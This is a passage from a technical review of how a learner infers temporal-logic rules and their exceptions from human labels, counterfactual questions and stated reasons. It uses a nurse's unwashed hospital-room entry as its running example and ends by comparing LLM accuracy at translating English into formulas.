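When the learner considered the simplest rivals first, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the environments. These totals include the initial ten, which suggests it asked 6.2 and 2.5 further questions. The 2.5 may be slightly too low, because some environment runs recorded as few as five labels in total. Presumably some of the random initial traces were identical and counted only once.

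The learner needed more labels for larger rules. On unrestricted traces, the average rose from 10.6 labels for rules of size 2 to 20.9 for rules of size 7, where size is the number of operators and facts in the formula. For the largest rules, the learner generated 3.9 million formulas on average. If each label eliminated half of the remaining formulas, it would take about 22 labels to reach a single formula, so the learner did about as well as halving, though many of the formulas were different ways of writing the same rule.

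These results come from favourable conditions. A program with access to the target supplied every label without error, whereas people make mistakes. The learner also had the size of the target to within one, which it would not have on a ward.

The choice of operators also affects whether the learner can reach the right rule. Roy and Huang's list does not include weak until. Without it, the strict washing rule has size 6, and the obvious way to write the alarm exception has size 10. Even with a size limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Adding weak until would reduce the alarm exception to size 5.

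The learner has to limit the list of rules it considers. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that for most fragments of temporal logic, no finite set of labelled finite traces singles out a formula from all the others. Suppose the true rule is that a nurse must eventually wash. If the demonstrator accepts a trace in which she first washes at the hundredth step, the learner can rule out "she must wash within 50 steps", but not "she must wash within 200 steps". However many traces the learner asks about, some longer deadline will fit all the answers.

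A learner can identify a rule from membership questions only if some finite set of examples singles it out, as *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022) points out. A size limit makes this possible by excluding all but finitely many deadlines. ten Cate and colleagues propose another solution, in which a single example stands for a family of traces, such as "any number of steps in which nothing happens, and then a wash". They prove that, in one fragment of the logic, such patterns can single out a formula where ordinary finite traces cannot. A nurse could probably answer a question about such a pattern, though ten Cate and colleagues did not test this on people.

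### Stopping too early

Because the list of rivals is very long, Roy and Huang also tested a learner that compared the hypothesis with just the three highest-ranked rivals in each round and stopped after a round that produced no question. On unrestricted traces it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals. In the environments it succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80.

Every failure occurred because the three rivals were all equivalent to the hypothesis, so the learner had nothing to ask about them and stopped, although formulas that differed from the hypothesis were further down the list. Ranking rivals by how closely they resembled the hypothesis gave the worst result on unrestricted traces, because the closest rivals were often the same rule in different words. The learner did better when it started with rivals that behaved very differently, or with those whose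 distinguishing traces would split the list most evenly.

Equivalent rivals are more common in environments than on unrestricted traces because two formulas may differ only on events that never happen in the environment. In the taxi world, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the taxi picks up the passenger and then delivers them" agree on every possible trace. The full comparison discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run in the environments and 12 to 20 on unrestricted traces.

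The same problem would arise in the ward if alarms and equipment always occurred together. A learner that could ask only about possible visits would treat the alarm exception and the carrying exception as one rule. If it could also ask about visits that never occur, it could ask whether entering unwashed would be acceptable during an alarm for someone carrying no equipment.

A learner can also check a rule before relying on it by drawing random cases, asking for their labels and seeing whether the rule agrees. Angluin suggests this as a practical substitute for an equivalence question. If the rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, the probability that it passes P independent tests is at most (1 − ε)^P, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting e^(−εP) equal to a small probability δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/P. So with probability at least 1 − δ, either a test exposes an error or the rule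 is wrong on at most ln(1/δ)/P of cases. With δ at 5%, this limit is about 5% for 60 tests and about 1% for 300.

Roy and Huang used such tests to check the rules from the runs that stopped early. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong rules. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong rules, and 300 tests exposed 21. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the rules that escaped detection disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random traces. Their errors were on sequences that a randomly moving agent rarely produces.

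Random tests work poorly when a violation occurs under unusual circumstances. If alarms coincide with one entry in 200, a random sample of 60 entries has only about a one-in-four chance of including an alarm. Even if it does, that entry won't help distinguish the strict rule from the alarm exception if the nurse washed first. A learner that chooses its own case can ask about an unwashed entry during an alarm, and one answer will distinguish the two. Random tests would also be tiresome for the nurse, since 60 verdicts are several times as many as the learner usually needed to find the rule.

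### A robot that performs the uncertain case

The robot-training system that Shah, Wadhwania and Shah developed in 2020 assigns a probability to each candidate formula, whereas Roy and Huang's learner does not record which candidates are more likely. The robot can therefore calculate the probability that a performance is acceptable by adding up the probabilities of the formulas it satisfies. It then carries out the performance whose probability is closest to 50% and asks the person to judge it, a strategy called uncertainty sampling. An answer that the robot could already predict with 99% confidence would usually teach it very little.

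Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a robot setting a dinner table. The robot assigns probability 1 to two rules, that it must put down the bowl and that it must leave out the fork. It assigns probability 0.3 to a third rule, that the plate must go down before the bowl. If it could not ask, it would put down the plate and then the bowl, which is acceptable whether or not the third rule holds. To learn more, it puts down only the bowl and asks the demonstrator to judge the result, which has a 70% chance of being acceptable. It would learn nothing by asking about putting down the fork, because that is certain to be unacceptable.

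The researchers first tested the method in a simulation in which an agent had to visit certain places in a permitted order and avoid others. Each run started with two correct demonstrations. The robot then received one to six more pieces of information, which were either answers about performances it had chosen, answers about random performances, or more correct demonstrations. They did 200 runs for each number of additional pieces. They scored the final belief by the proportion of requirements that its formulas shared with the true rule, out of all the requirements in either.

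Chosen questions gave the highest scores, and their lead grew as the robot received more information. Random questions left the robot more uncertain than chosen ones. Further demonstrations made it about as confident as chosen questions did, but its beliefs were less accurate, so it was sometimes confident about something false.

Their formula for updating the belief helps explain this. When a demonstration satisfies two rules, the formula gives twice as much weight to the one with an extra requirement, because a demonstration is less likely to satisfy a stricter rule by chance. If the plate happens to go down before the bowl in eight demonstrations, the evidence favours a plate-first rule by 2^8, or 256 to 1, even if the demonstrator does not care about the order. The robot can find out whether the order matters by putting down the bowl without a plate.

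In the table-setting study, 15 of the 27 participants taught the robot in person and 12 taught it remotely. The first task, which 21 of them taught, required all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The other six taught a task in which the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was forbidden. The robot ranked the correct rule first for 14 of the 21 participants and for 2 of the 6. For six of the remaining 11, its top-ranked rule differed from the correct one by a single requirement.

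The paper's introduction reports the accuracy of the robot's beliefs as an average similarity of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92, while its results section gives a median of 0.83, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.94. Both could be correct, since the average and median of the same scores usually differ. The medians for the two tasks were 0.87 and 0.78. The study had no comparison group, so only the simulation shows that choosing questions works better than giving more demonstrations.

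The robot made no errors in its final performances, even though it ranked the exact rule first for only 16 of the 27 participants. This was possible because a robot that follows an over-strict rule still sets an acceptable table. Similarly, a delivery robot that always washed would never break the washing rule, whatever exceptions the rule has. A learner that judges other people's behaviour needs a more accurate rule, because an over-strict one would lead it to mistake permitted exceptions for violations.

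### When the demonstration is a slip

Because Shah and colleagues assume that every demonstration is acceptable, their formula gives only a tiny weight, ε, to a rule that rejects a demonstration. They also assume that people always label the robot's performances correctly.

Before the nurse entered without washing, the learner gave the strict rule a probability of 0.8, the alarm exception 0.1, the carrying exception about 0.07 and no rule about 0.03. If ε is 0.01 and the learner treats her entry as an acceptable demonstration, the probability of the strict rule falls to about 0.02, while the alarm exception rises to 0.53 and the carrying exception to 0.36. If the nurse just forgot to wash, the learner will probably adopt an exception that does not exist.

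The simplest fix is to ask the nurse whether her entry was acceptable before using it as evidence. This needs no new mathematics, because Shah and colleagues' method can already learn from unacceptable performances, although it assumes that the robot produced them. If she says the entry was unacceptable, the same formula raises the probability of the strict rule from 0.8 to more than 0.99, whereas it nearly eliminates the rule if she says the entry was acceptable.

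### Three cases for the nurse

If the nurse says her entry was acceptable, the learner still has to tell the other three candidates apart. It can do so by describing two more visits in which someone enters without washing and asking her to judge each one.

| Unwashed entry | Strict rule | Alarm exception | Carrying exception | No such rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and equipment, as observed | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
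| Equipment only | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Neither | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The learner asks about these cases in order and stops at the first one that the nurse calls unacceptable. If she rejects her own entry, only the strict rule remains. If she accepts her own entry but rejects the one with equipment only, the alarm exception remains. If she accepts both, the learner asks about an entry with neither circumstance. There is a carrying exception if she rejects that entry, and no rule if she accepts it.

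After the episode, the four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The learner therefore needs one question with probability 0.4, two with probability 0.3, and three with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 questions. No other series of yes-or-no questions has a lower average for these probabilities.

Choosing the case closest to 50% does not quite guarantee this result. The observed entry has a 60% chance of being acceptable and an unwashed entry with an alarm but no equipment has a 40% chance, so the two are tied. Starting with the alarm alone would always take two questions. Starting with the observed entry takes slightly fewer on average, and the nurse can answer without imagining a new case.

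A learner that ignored the probabilities would do worse. Suppose it started with the simplest hypothesis, that there is no rule, and asked about the shortest trace that distinguishes this hypothesis from the strict rule. The question would be whether a nurse may go in unwashed when there is no alarm and no equipment. The answer would be no with probability 0.9, which would leave three candidates. The learner would then test the alarm exception and, if necessary, the carrying exception, for an average of 2.5 questions in total.

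The learner should describe these visits to the nurse. Shah and colleagues' robot can show people a badly set table without doing any harm, but a hospital robot should not enter a sterile room unwashed to find out whether that is allowed. The description must include enough detail for the nurse to judge the visit. The trace {carry, enter} contains only two facts, and the nurse may want to know what the equipment is and whether a patient is waiting for it. Angluin raised a similar problem with medical images, where it might be hard for a system to generate a realistic X-ray showing only the features in question.

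The learner should ask whether the entry complied with the washing rule, and treat whether it was the right thing to do as a separate question. If the learner asks whether the entry was "acceptable", the nurse may say yes because answering the alarm was more important than washing. The learner would then rule out the strict rule, even though the nurse still thinks it applies and that a stronger duty outweighed it.

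Finally, the answers can mislead a learner whose list of candidate exceptions is incomplete. Suppose the real rule excuses an unwashed entry only when there is an alarm and the nurse is also carrying equipment. She would accept her own entry and reject the one with equipment but no alarm. Only the alarm exception would then be left on the list, so the learner would conclude that an alarm is enough by itself. A question about an alarm with no equipment would expose the mistake, but the learner would have no reason to ask it without another candidate to test.

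## What do altered versions of the episode reveal?

The labelling sequence fails in that case because the learner asks only questions that separate rules already on its list. The learner can avoid this by asking about altered versions of the episode instead. To look for an exception, it keeps the violation fixed and removes a circumstance. For example, the nurse went in unwashed while an alarm sounded and her hands were full. The learner can ask her whether going in unwashed would still have complied with the washing rule if there had been no alarm, or if her hands had been empty. If she accepts the original entry but rejects the one without the alarm, the exception depends on the alarm.

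### Removing each circumstance in turn

The real rule might allow people to enter unwashed only if there is an alarm and they are carrying equipment, which is written "(enter implies (alarm and carry)) W wash". In that case, the earlier sequence stops once the nurse has rejected an entry with equipment only, and it returns the alarm exception. A robot using the returned rule would wrongly excuse people who enter unwashed during an alarm without equipment.

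A learner that removes each circumstance in turn also asks about an alarm with no equipment. The nurse rejects that entry too, so none of the four candidates fits her answers. Unless she has made a mistake, the list must be incomplete, and her answers suggest adding an exception that requires both circumstances.

The extra question raises the average only slightly, from 1.9 questions in the earlier sequence to 2.2. With the original probabilities, the learner needs one question if the nurse rejects her own entry and three if she accepts it, which averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

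Roy and Huang measured how often a learner succeeds when the right rule is missing from its list. Their learner can use a hint to restrict the formulas it considers, and it widens the search only if none of them fits the labels. Without hints, it succeeded every time. When the hint was wrong about the kind of rule, it succeeded in 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 in simulated environments. When the hint stated a specific requirement that was false, it succeeded in 58 of 100. Such a learner stops searching if a wrong formula fits every label, and the alarm exception similarly fit the nurse's first two answers.

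### What single changes miss

The table below adds two exceptions to the original list. It shows whether each rule would permit an unwashed entry.

| Rule | As observed | No alarm | No equipment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | No | No | No | No |
| Alarm exception | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carrying exception | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exception needs both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
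| No such rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing one circumstance at a time does not distinguish the last two rows. If either circumstance is enough to excuse the nurse, the equipment still excuses her when the learner removes the alarm, and the alarm still excuses her when the learner removes the equipment. She would give the same answers if there were no rule, so the learner needs to ask one more question, with both circumstances removed.

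It could instead remove circumstances cumulatively, restoring each one only if the entry is unacceptable without it. Fionda and colleagues describe a similar procedure for finding a set of facts that guarantees a formula's verdict, with a number of checks proportional to the number of facts. On the ward, this procedure would distinguish an either-or exception from the absence of a rule, because the entry becomes unacceptable once both circumstances are removed. But it would find only one of the two exceptions, the one whose circumstance it tests last. If it removed the alarm first, for example, it would return only the carrying exception.

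With k circumstances, both procedures take k questions after the observed entry. Asking about every combination would identify all six rules in the table, but there are 2^k combinations, or 32 for five circumstances and 1,024 for ten. A learner could skip some of these if it assumed that adding a circumstance never cancels an excuse. Even then, five circumstances allow 7,581 rules, and telling them all apart takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Five single removals are therefore enough only if the learner also assumes something about the form of the exception, for example that every relevant circumstance is necessary.

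Even testing every combination of removals can miss an exception that depends on something the learner has not listed, such as the time of day or the patient's condition. Removals also cannot reveal that an exception depends on something being absent. For example, an alarm may excuse the nurse from washing only if no colleague is already attending to it. To find that out, the learner has to add a colleague to the episode and ask whether the nurse should then have washed. Her answer also helps to tell an exception from a conflict of duties, although a yes may only mean that the exception is narrower than the learner thought.

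Fionda and colleagues alter individual facts at individual steps, so a trace with ten facts and five steps allows 50 single changes. Their alterations keep the number of steps the same, so they can't turn the one-step trace {alarm, carry, enter} into the two-step trace {alarm}, {enter}, where the alarm stops just before the nurse goes in.

A verdict may also change only when several facts change together. Fionda and colleagues searched real event logs for minimal sets of changes that reverse a verdict. In a log of sepsis cases, their program listed every explanation for 220 instances and ran out of time on 624. Among the 220, the median set contained 12 facts. A rule about one doorway should need far fewer, but the result suggests that a single change may not always be enough.

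### Choosing what to change

The purpose of a rule can suggest which circumstances to try first. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against cutting in line. They asked people to judge short stories in which somebody wanted to go to the front for a particular reason. Twelve stories were set in a deli, seven in a bathroom queue and six at airport security. Of the 407 participants, 301 passed the attention checks.

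The researchers suggest that a customer is usually allowed to go to the front of a deli line for a glass of tap water but not to buy a soda, even if both requests cause the same delay. So an exception may depend on what the line is for, not just on how long other people have to wait. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes stories written to vary whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose, who benefits or suffers, and by how much. A learner on the ward could similarly start by varying circumstances that affect the risk of infection or the urgency of the visit, and leave the colour of the nurse's uniform until later.

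A learner with a belief can also calculate which alteration should reduce its uncertainty most. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference questions, which ask a person which of two courses of action is better. The system samples several possible sets of preferences from its belief and plans what a robot should do under each. It then searches for a setting in which comparing two of these plans would be especially informative. For example, it might change a delivery robot's path from grass to gravel, or move a laptop on a table that a robot is carrying coffee across.

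Tung and colleagues tested the system with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, to check what the system learned. The median correlation between the learned and true preferences was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for navigation. A method that compared random movements in random settings scored 0.75 and 0.57, and one that relied on the system's current best guess scored 0.51 and 0.38. All the differences were significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. In simulations, the system learned more slowly or less accurately when it could not change the setting.

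The same search could choose alterations for the nurse, but the preference model would have to change. In *CRED*, each feature of a plan adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit, regardless of the other features. This model cannot represent an exception that requires both an alarm and equipment unless the designer includes that combination as a separate feature.

### Cases that could not happen

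Some alterations describe events that never occur. If nurses on this ward bring equipment only when an alarm sounds, nobody there has seen a nurse carry it into the room without one. The nurse can still judge that case, but she may have to invent a reason for the visit. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback on observed behaviour from feedback on hypothetical cases, and warns against assuming that the hypothetical cases resemble what the system does. Her judgment may help identify the rule, but it is little evidence of how often the exception will matter.

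Unnatural cases can also be harder to judge. In Tung and colleagues' user study, the method that used random movements did not require the robot to reach its goal. People gave this method's questions a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease of comparison, and gave questions from *CRED* a 6. They also reported a higher mental workload with the random method.

When the learner changes one fact, the nurse may imagine that others have changed too. Without the alarm, she has no emergency to respond to, so she may picture a routine delivery and judge that instead. Taking away her equipment also frees her hands to use the sink. She might then reject the entry because she could have washed, even if the rule doesn't mention equipment. To find out whether equipment itself matters or only having a free hand, the learner could ask about a nurse who is pushing equipment on a trolley and has a hand free.

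The learner can reduce the problem by specifying that no alarm had sounded but the patient needed the same machine just as urgently. It still cannot keep everything else fixed, because an alarm is partly a sign of urgency. If the nurse says that the urgency mattered and the sound did not, then "alarm" was the wrong fact to use in the rule.

### Showing people an altered version

People may find it easier to respond to an altered episode than to an open question about which circumstances matter. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, using robots that fail in unfamiliar scenes. In their example, a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when a user asks for a glass one. The user demonstrates what it should have done. The system then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot behave as demonstrated,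 such as making the mug ceramic. The user sees the altered version and says whether the mug's material should matter.

In a pilot study, five people tried to choose the relevant features without seeing an altered version, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many because they did not know which features would affect the robot. The other three chose too few because they struggled to imagine scenes other than the one in front of them. A nurse could make either mistake if the learner simply asked her to list the circumstances that excused her entry.

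The main study had 20 participants, who each completed 12 tasks in three simulated environments, giving 240 responses. They watched the robot fail, said which feature they thought had caused the failure, then saw an altered version of the episode and answered again. In all three environments, they identified the cause significantly more accurately with the altered version. The improvement was greatest for a robot arm that handled objects with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours.

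Peng and colleagues call the experiment between-subjects, but in the procedure they describe, the same people answered first without the altered version and then with it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from answering a second time. The demonstrations also came from a program, whereas in practice the user would have to provide them.

Participants also had to judge whether the changed feature should matter. When the task depended on that feature, for example because it specified a blue object, they correctly rejected the altered version 79% of the time. If a nurse recognised relevant circumstances at that rate, and her errors were independent, she would give both answers needed to reveal the two-circumstance exception about 62% of the time. Her rate could be higher, because judging a familiar rule may be easier than judging an artificial task.

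The altered versions in this study showed what the robot would do, which the system could work out by running the robot's software in the changed scene. A learner cannot do the same with the nurse, but it can ask whether entering without washing would have been acceptable if there had been no alarm, even if it does not know what she would have done.

### Asking when the entry would have been right

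If the nurse says her entry broke the rule, the learner will usually learn nothing more by removing circumstances from the episode. The rule may still have an exception that did not apply this time, and the learner can look for one by asking in what situation the same entry would have been all right.

Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, built this kind of answer into TAMER, which trains an agent through a person's approval or disapproval of its actions. In their version, a trainer who disapproves of an action can name another state in which it would have been good. On the ward, the trainer might say that going in unwashed was wrong but would have been right if the patient had stopped breathing, which has the form of an exception. The trainer can instead name a better action for the same state, which is a kind of correction.

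Karalus and Lindner tested both additions in three simulated tasks, with 25 random starting points and a trained program acting as the trainer. Both sped up learning overall, mainly in the early stages. Alternative actions helped more than alternative states, which brought little benefit in some tasks. When the researchers made some of the feedback random, by setting its quality to 0.75, alternative actions still helped, but agents given alternative states struggled to match ordinary TAMER. There are usually many more states than actions, so a state chosen at random is less likely to be informative.

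Altered versions of the agent's own situation also helped more than correct examples from unrelated situations. However, the researchers trained the agent to contrast each altered version with the original, but did not do this with unrelated examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the choice of example.

These experiments had no human participants, so they do not show how easily people can think of alternative states. Karalus and Lindner suggest letting a trainer drag objects around in a picture of the scene. A single alternative state would also leave the exception unclear. If the trainer describes an alarm, a collapsed patient and a nurse with full hands, the learner has to remove these circumstances one at a time to find out which matter.

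### Did she mean to skip the wash?

A verdict on an altered episode helps to identify the rule, but it does not show whether the violation was deliberate. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use altered episodes to study intention in software. Their method compares an agent's behaviour with the behaviour that would make an outcome most likely and the behaviour that would make it least likely. From the highest, lowest and actual probabilities of the outcome, it calculates two numbers:

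- scope of agency = highest − lowest
- intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a car could keep the probability of hitting a pedestrian down to 10% or raise it to 60%, and its actual driving makes it 50%. The scope of agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the car's choices matter a good deal. The intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, so the car is driving almost as if it were trying to cause the collision. The method averages both numbers over the steps of an episode, and the average for the quotient gives more weight to steps where the car has more influence.

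The test case was a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the car's view. The original trace had an intention quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of 0.18. The researchers required at least 0.75 and 0.5 before calling the collision intentional, so the result was inconclusive. The system then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. It kept only traces that were possible in its model and still ended in a collision. Across 21 traces, including the original, the averages were 0.84 and 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence of intention.

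The researchers analysed two other driving programs in the same scenario. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 traces, which was evidence against intention. The other remained inconclusive after 100 traces, with a quotient of 0.53. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba presents the same two measures as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

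To apply this method to the nurse, the learner would need her policy, which is what she would do in every relevant situation. An investigator can get a program's policy from its code, but the learner has only seen how the nurse behaved on certain visits. It could estimate the rest, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about when she forgets. Even her exact policy would not be enough, because a nurse who always forgets to wash during alarms has the same policy as one who deliberately skips washing then. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not account for the agent's beliefs, so it could not identify a nurse who thought the room was not sterile.

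*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a robot that works without the policy. It considers actions an imperfect demonstrator might have intended but did not perform, and looks for behaviour that consistently explains the demonstrations. A similar learner might infer from the nurse's usual washing that she had meant to wash this time too. But her usual washing is also compatible with an exception for alarms, so the learner would again have to rely on assumptions about her errors.

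The learner could ask the nurse whether she would have gone in unwashed if the sink had been beside the door and there had been no hurry. If she says yes, the omission was probably deliberate or based on a false belief. If she says no, she may have skipped the wash because of the emergency, or she may have forgotten and be assuming that she would have remembered.

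## What does asking for a reason add?

If the nurse says she would have washed at a nearer sink, the learner still doesn't know whether she forgot or put the emergency first, so it can ask her why she went in unwashed. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict on a trace, a reason can reveal a fact, a duty or a belief that the learner never considered.

| What the nurse might say | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The alarm was going." | The alarm matters, either as an exception to the washing rule or because it called for something more urgent. |
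| "I had to get to the patient." | Another duty may outrank washing. |
| "I forgot." | The entry was a slip, so it is not evidence for an exception. |
| "I thought this room wasn't sterile today." | She accepts the rule but was wrong about the facts. |
| "I used the gel in the corridor." | The rule may accept something that the learner does not record. |

No formula built from "wash", "enter", "alarm" and "carry" can express the reply about gel, so the learner has to add a new fact before it can write the rule as "(not enter) W (wash or gel)". It also needs a way to detect gel, and it should reconsider its old records, since some demonstrators who entered without washing may have complied by using gel.

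### What a reason looks like in temporal logic

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, reverse the roles, so that a person asks a robot to justify what it did. In their example, a user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot has only enough money for one. It has two rules, which apply to each item separately:

- always not (leave and holding the item and not bought the item)
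- eventually (leave and holding the item)

The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so bringing home more items can never justify breaking it. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, which breaks the second rule.

If the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the system first checks that the premise is true. It then looks for a course of action in which the robot would have done so. If there were none, it would reply that leaving with everything was impossible. Here it finds one, in which the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch and walks out. It compares the rules that the two courses of action break, and replies that the alternative would have broken more important ones. The user can then ask what the robot would have done in the alternative, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse.

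A full reason of this kind therefore includes an alternative, a rule that the alternative would have broken, and a ranking of that rule above the one the robot broke. "The alarm was going" leaves all of these unstated, but the learner can ask the nurse what would have happened if she had stopped to wash. If she says she would have reached the patient too late, she has named a competing duty and ranked it above washing, so the washing rule can stay as it is. If she says nobody needs to wash during an alarm, even people not responding to it, she is describing an exception.

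Her answer may also reveal a deadline. If she only had to respond at some point, "always (alarm implies eventually respond)", she could wash first. The two duties conflict only if she has to respond before she could finish washing.

The dialogue system handles only rules that apply a single "always" or "eventually" to a list of facts, so it cannot process weak until. The rule against stealing doesn't need weak until because it uses a fact about the past, that the robot has bought the item. If the learner similarly records "washed" as true from the first wash onwards, the strict rule becomes "always not (enter and not washed)". With the alarm exception, it becomes "always not (enter and not washed and not alarm)". A reason that names an excusing circumstance then adds just one fact to the list.

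Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot always follows the best plan under its rules, so it never has to explain an episode in which the alternative would have been better. The system therefore has no equivalent of "I forgot". A nurse who admits a slip is describing such an episode, and a learner that questions people must be able to accept her answer.

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, the user can also change the robot's rules by telling it what it must or may do. A new rule takes priority over all the old ones, and "you may" deletes a prohibition, which the user has to specify exactly. Neither command makes an exception to an existing rule. Before making a change permanent, the user can ask the robot what it would have done with that change in place. A learner could similarly tell the nurse what its proposed exception would allow before adopting it.

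### From an answer to a formula

Suppose the nurse says, "You don't stop to wash when there's an alarm." The learner can turn this into a formula in four steps:

1. Classify the answer as an exception, a competing duty, an error or a new fact, and ask a follow-up question if it could be more than one of these.
2. Match her words to the facts that the learner records. If nothing matches, ask what she means and add a fact.
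3. Write down only what the answer supports, as a partial requirement on the rule.
4. Test the result on a case where a likely misreading would give a different verdict.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that classifies sentences and matches words by answering fixed questions about the text. Given an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, it classifies the sentence as containing something to visit and something to avoid, then picks a place for each. A template turns these choices into a formula, so the formula is always grammatical.

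However, such a program cannot choose an option that nobody gave it. Schön and colleagues point out that its accuracy is the probability that it can express the intended rule, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses correctly. If one nurse in ten mentions something, such as gel, that is not among the options, the accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however well the program handles the other nine answers. The learner therefore needs a "none of these" option.

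The nurse's sentence is also ambiguous, because she does not say whether the alarm must still be sounding when she enters. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to ask about such problems before translating requirements. It looks for sentences with more than one reading and for missing times, numbers and conditions, which could include an unstated exception. One example requires a signal to decrease for the next 30 seconds if another signal exceeds 0.2. The system asks how much the first signal should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. In a human evaluation, its questions clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

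Even a clear sentence can lead to a wrong formula. In that example, the user answers that the signal should decrease by 0.5, starting when the other signal first exceeds 0.2. Fang and colleagues print a formula that starts the 30 seconds at time zero and requires the signal to stay below 0.5 rather than fall by 0.5.

The learner can also easily read too much into an answer when writing the partial requirement. The nurse has said that an alarm excuses an unwashed entry, but not that it is the only excuse. Requiring every acceptable visit to satisfy "(enter implies alarm) W wash" would rule out the carrying exception and the possibility that either circumstance is enough. Her answer supports only a permission, namely that the true rule accepts at least some unwashed entries during alarms. If she is right, this eliminates the strict rule but leaves every candidate that accepts what she did.

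A test case can reveal errors in the formula itself. Suppose a translator produced "((not enter) W wash) or eventually alarm". This looks similar to the intended rule, but it allows entry without washing if an alarm sounds at any time, even after the nurse has entered. The learner can expose the mistake by asking whether the trace {enter}, {alarm} complies.

The method in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) searches for such cases automatically. It translates each requirement five times, and a solver looks for a concrete situation in which two translations disagree. It flagged 12 of 64 requirements for haemodialysis as ambiguous, and none after clarification. The clarified translations agreed with one another, but they could all still be wrong about the intended meaning, so someone who knows the rule still has to judge the case.

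As a different check, the system in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. Good wording would help. In Kasenberg and colleagues' study of 89 participants, people rated the robot's explanations as easier to understand in ordinary English than with the formulas inserted almost word for word. But the ratings measured how well people felt they understood. Since people tend to approve whole specifications that are wrong, asking for a verdict on one well-chosen case is probably safer.

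### How accurately language models translate rules

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave correct formulas for only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. One incorrect formula required an output as soon as the system entered a certain mode, although the original requirement allowed a delay.

Newer models do much better. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues reported results on three sets of English sentences. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

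| Sentences | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a robot | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Deeply nested rules about colours | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Their own program is less accurate but small enough to run on a robot without a network connection, which might suit a hospital that does not want to send its nurses' answers elsewhere.

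The rover commands use 36 known facts and combine up to three of eleven standard patterns, while the rules about colours nest temporal operators in unusual ways. Bayat and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier test with 5,900 sentences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 68% to 69% of them correctly, and accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. Faulty test sentences caused some of the errors. When people reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on and corrected the faulty ones, average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points.

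The washing rule and its exceptions are short and follow a standard pattern, so they resemble the rover commands more than the rules about colours. If a nurse stated one of them in full, a current model would probably get it right more than nine times in ten.

Most of the remaining errors are in meaning, not grammar. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write grammatical formulas more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (2026), Danso, Hasan and colleagues found that the main source of error across 56 security requirements was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of the rule. The formula under which a later alarm excused an earlier entry has this fault. Models did substantially better when Danso and colleagues asked them to complete a Python program that builds the formula.

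All of these sentences state a requirement, whereas a reason like "The alarm was going" states only a fact, and the learner has to work out what it implies about the rule. The accuracy figures therefore do not cover this step, which may be the hardest part of interpreting a reason.

### Using a reason to rank or to exclude

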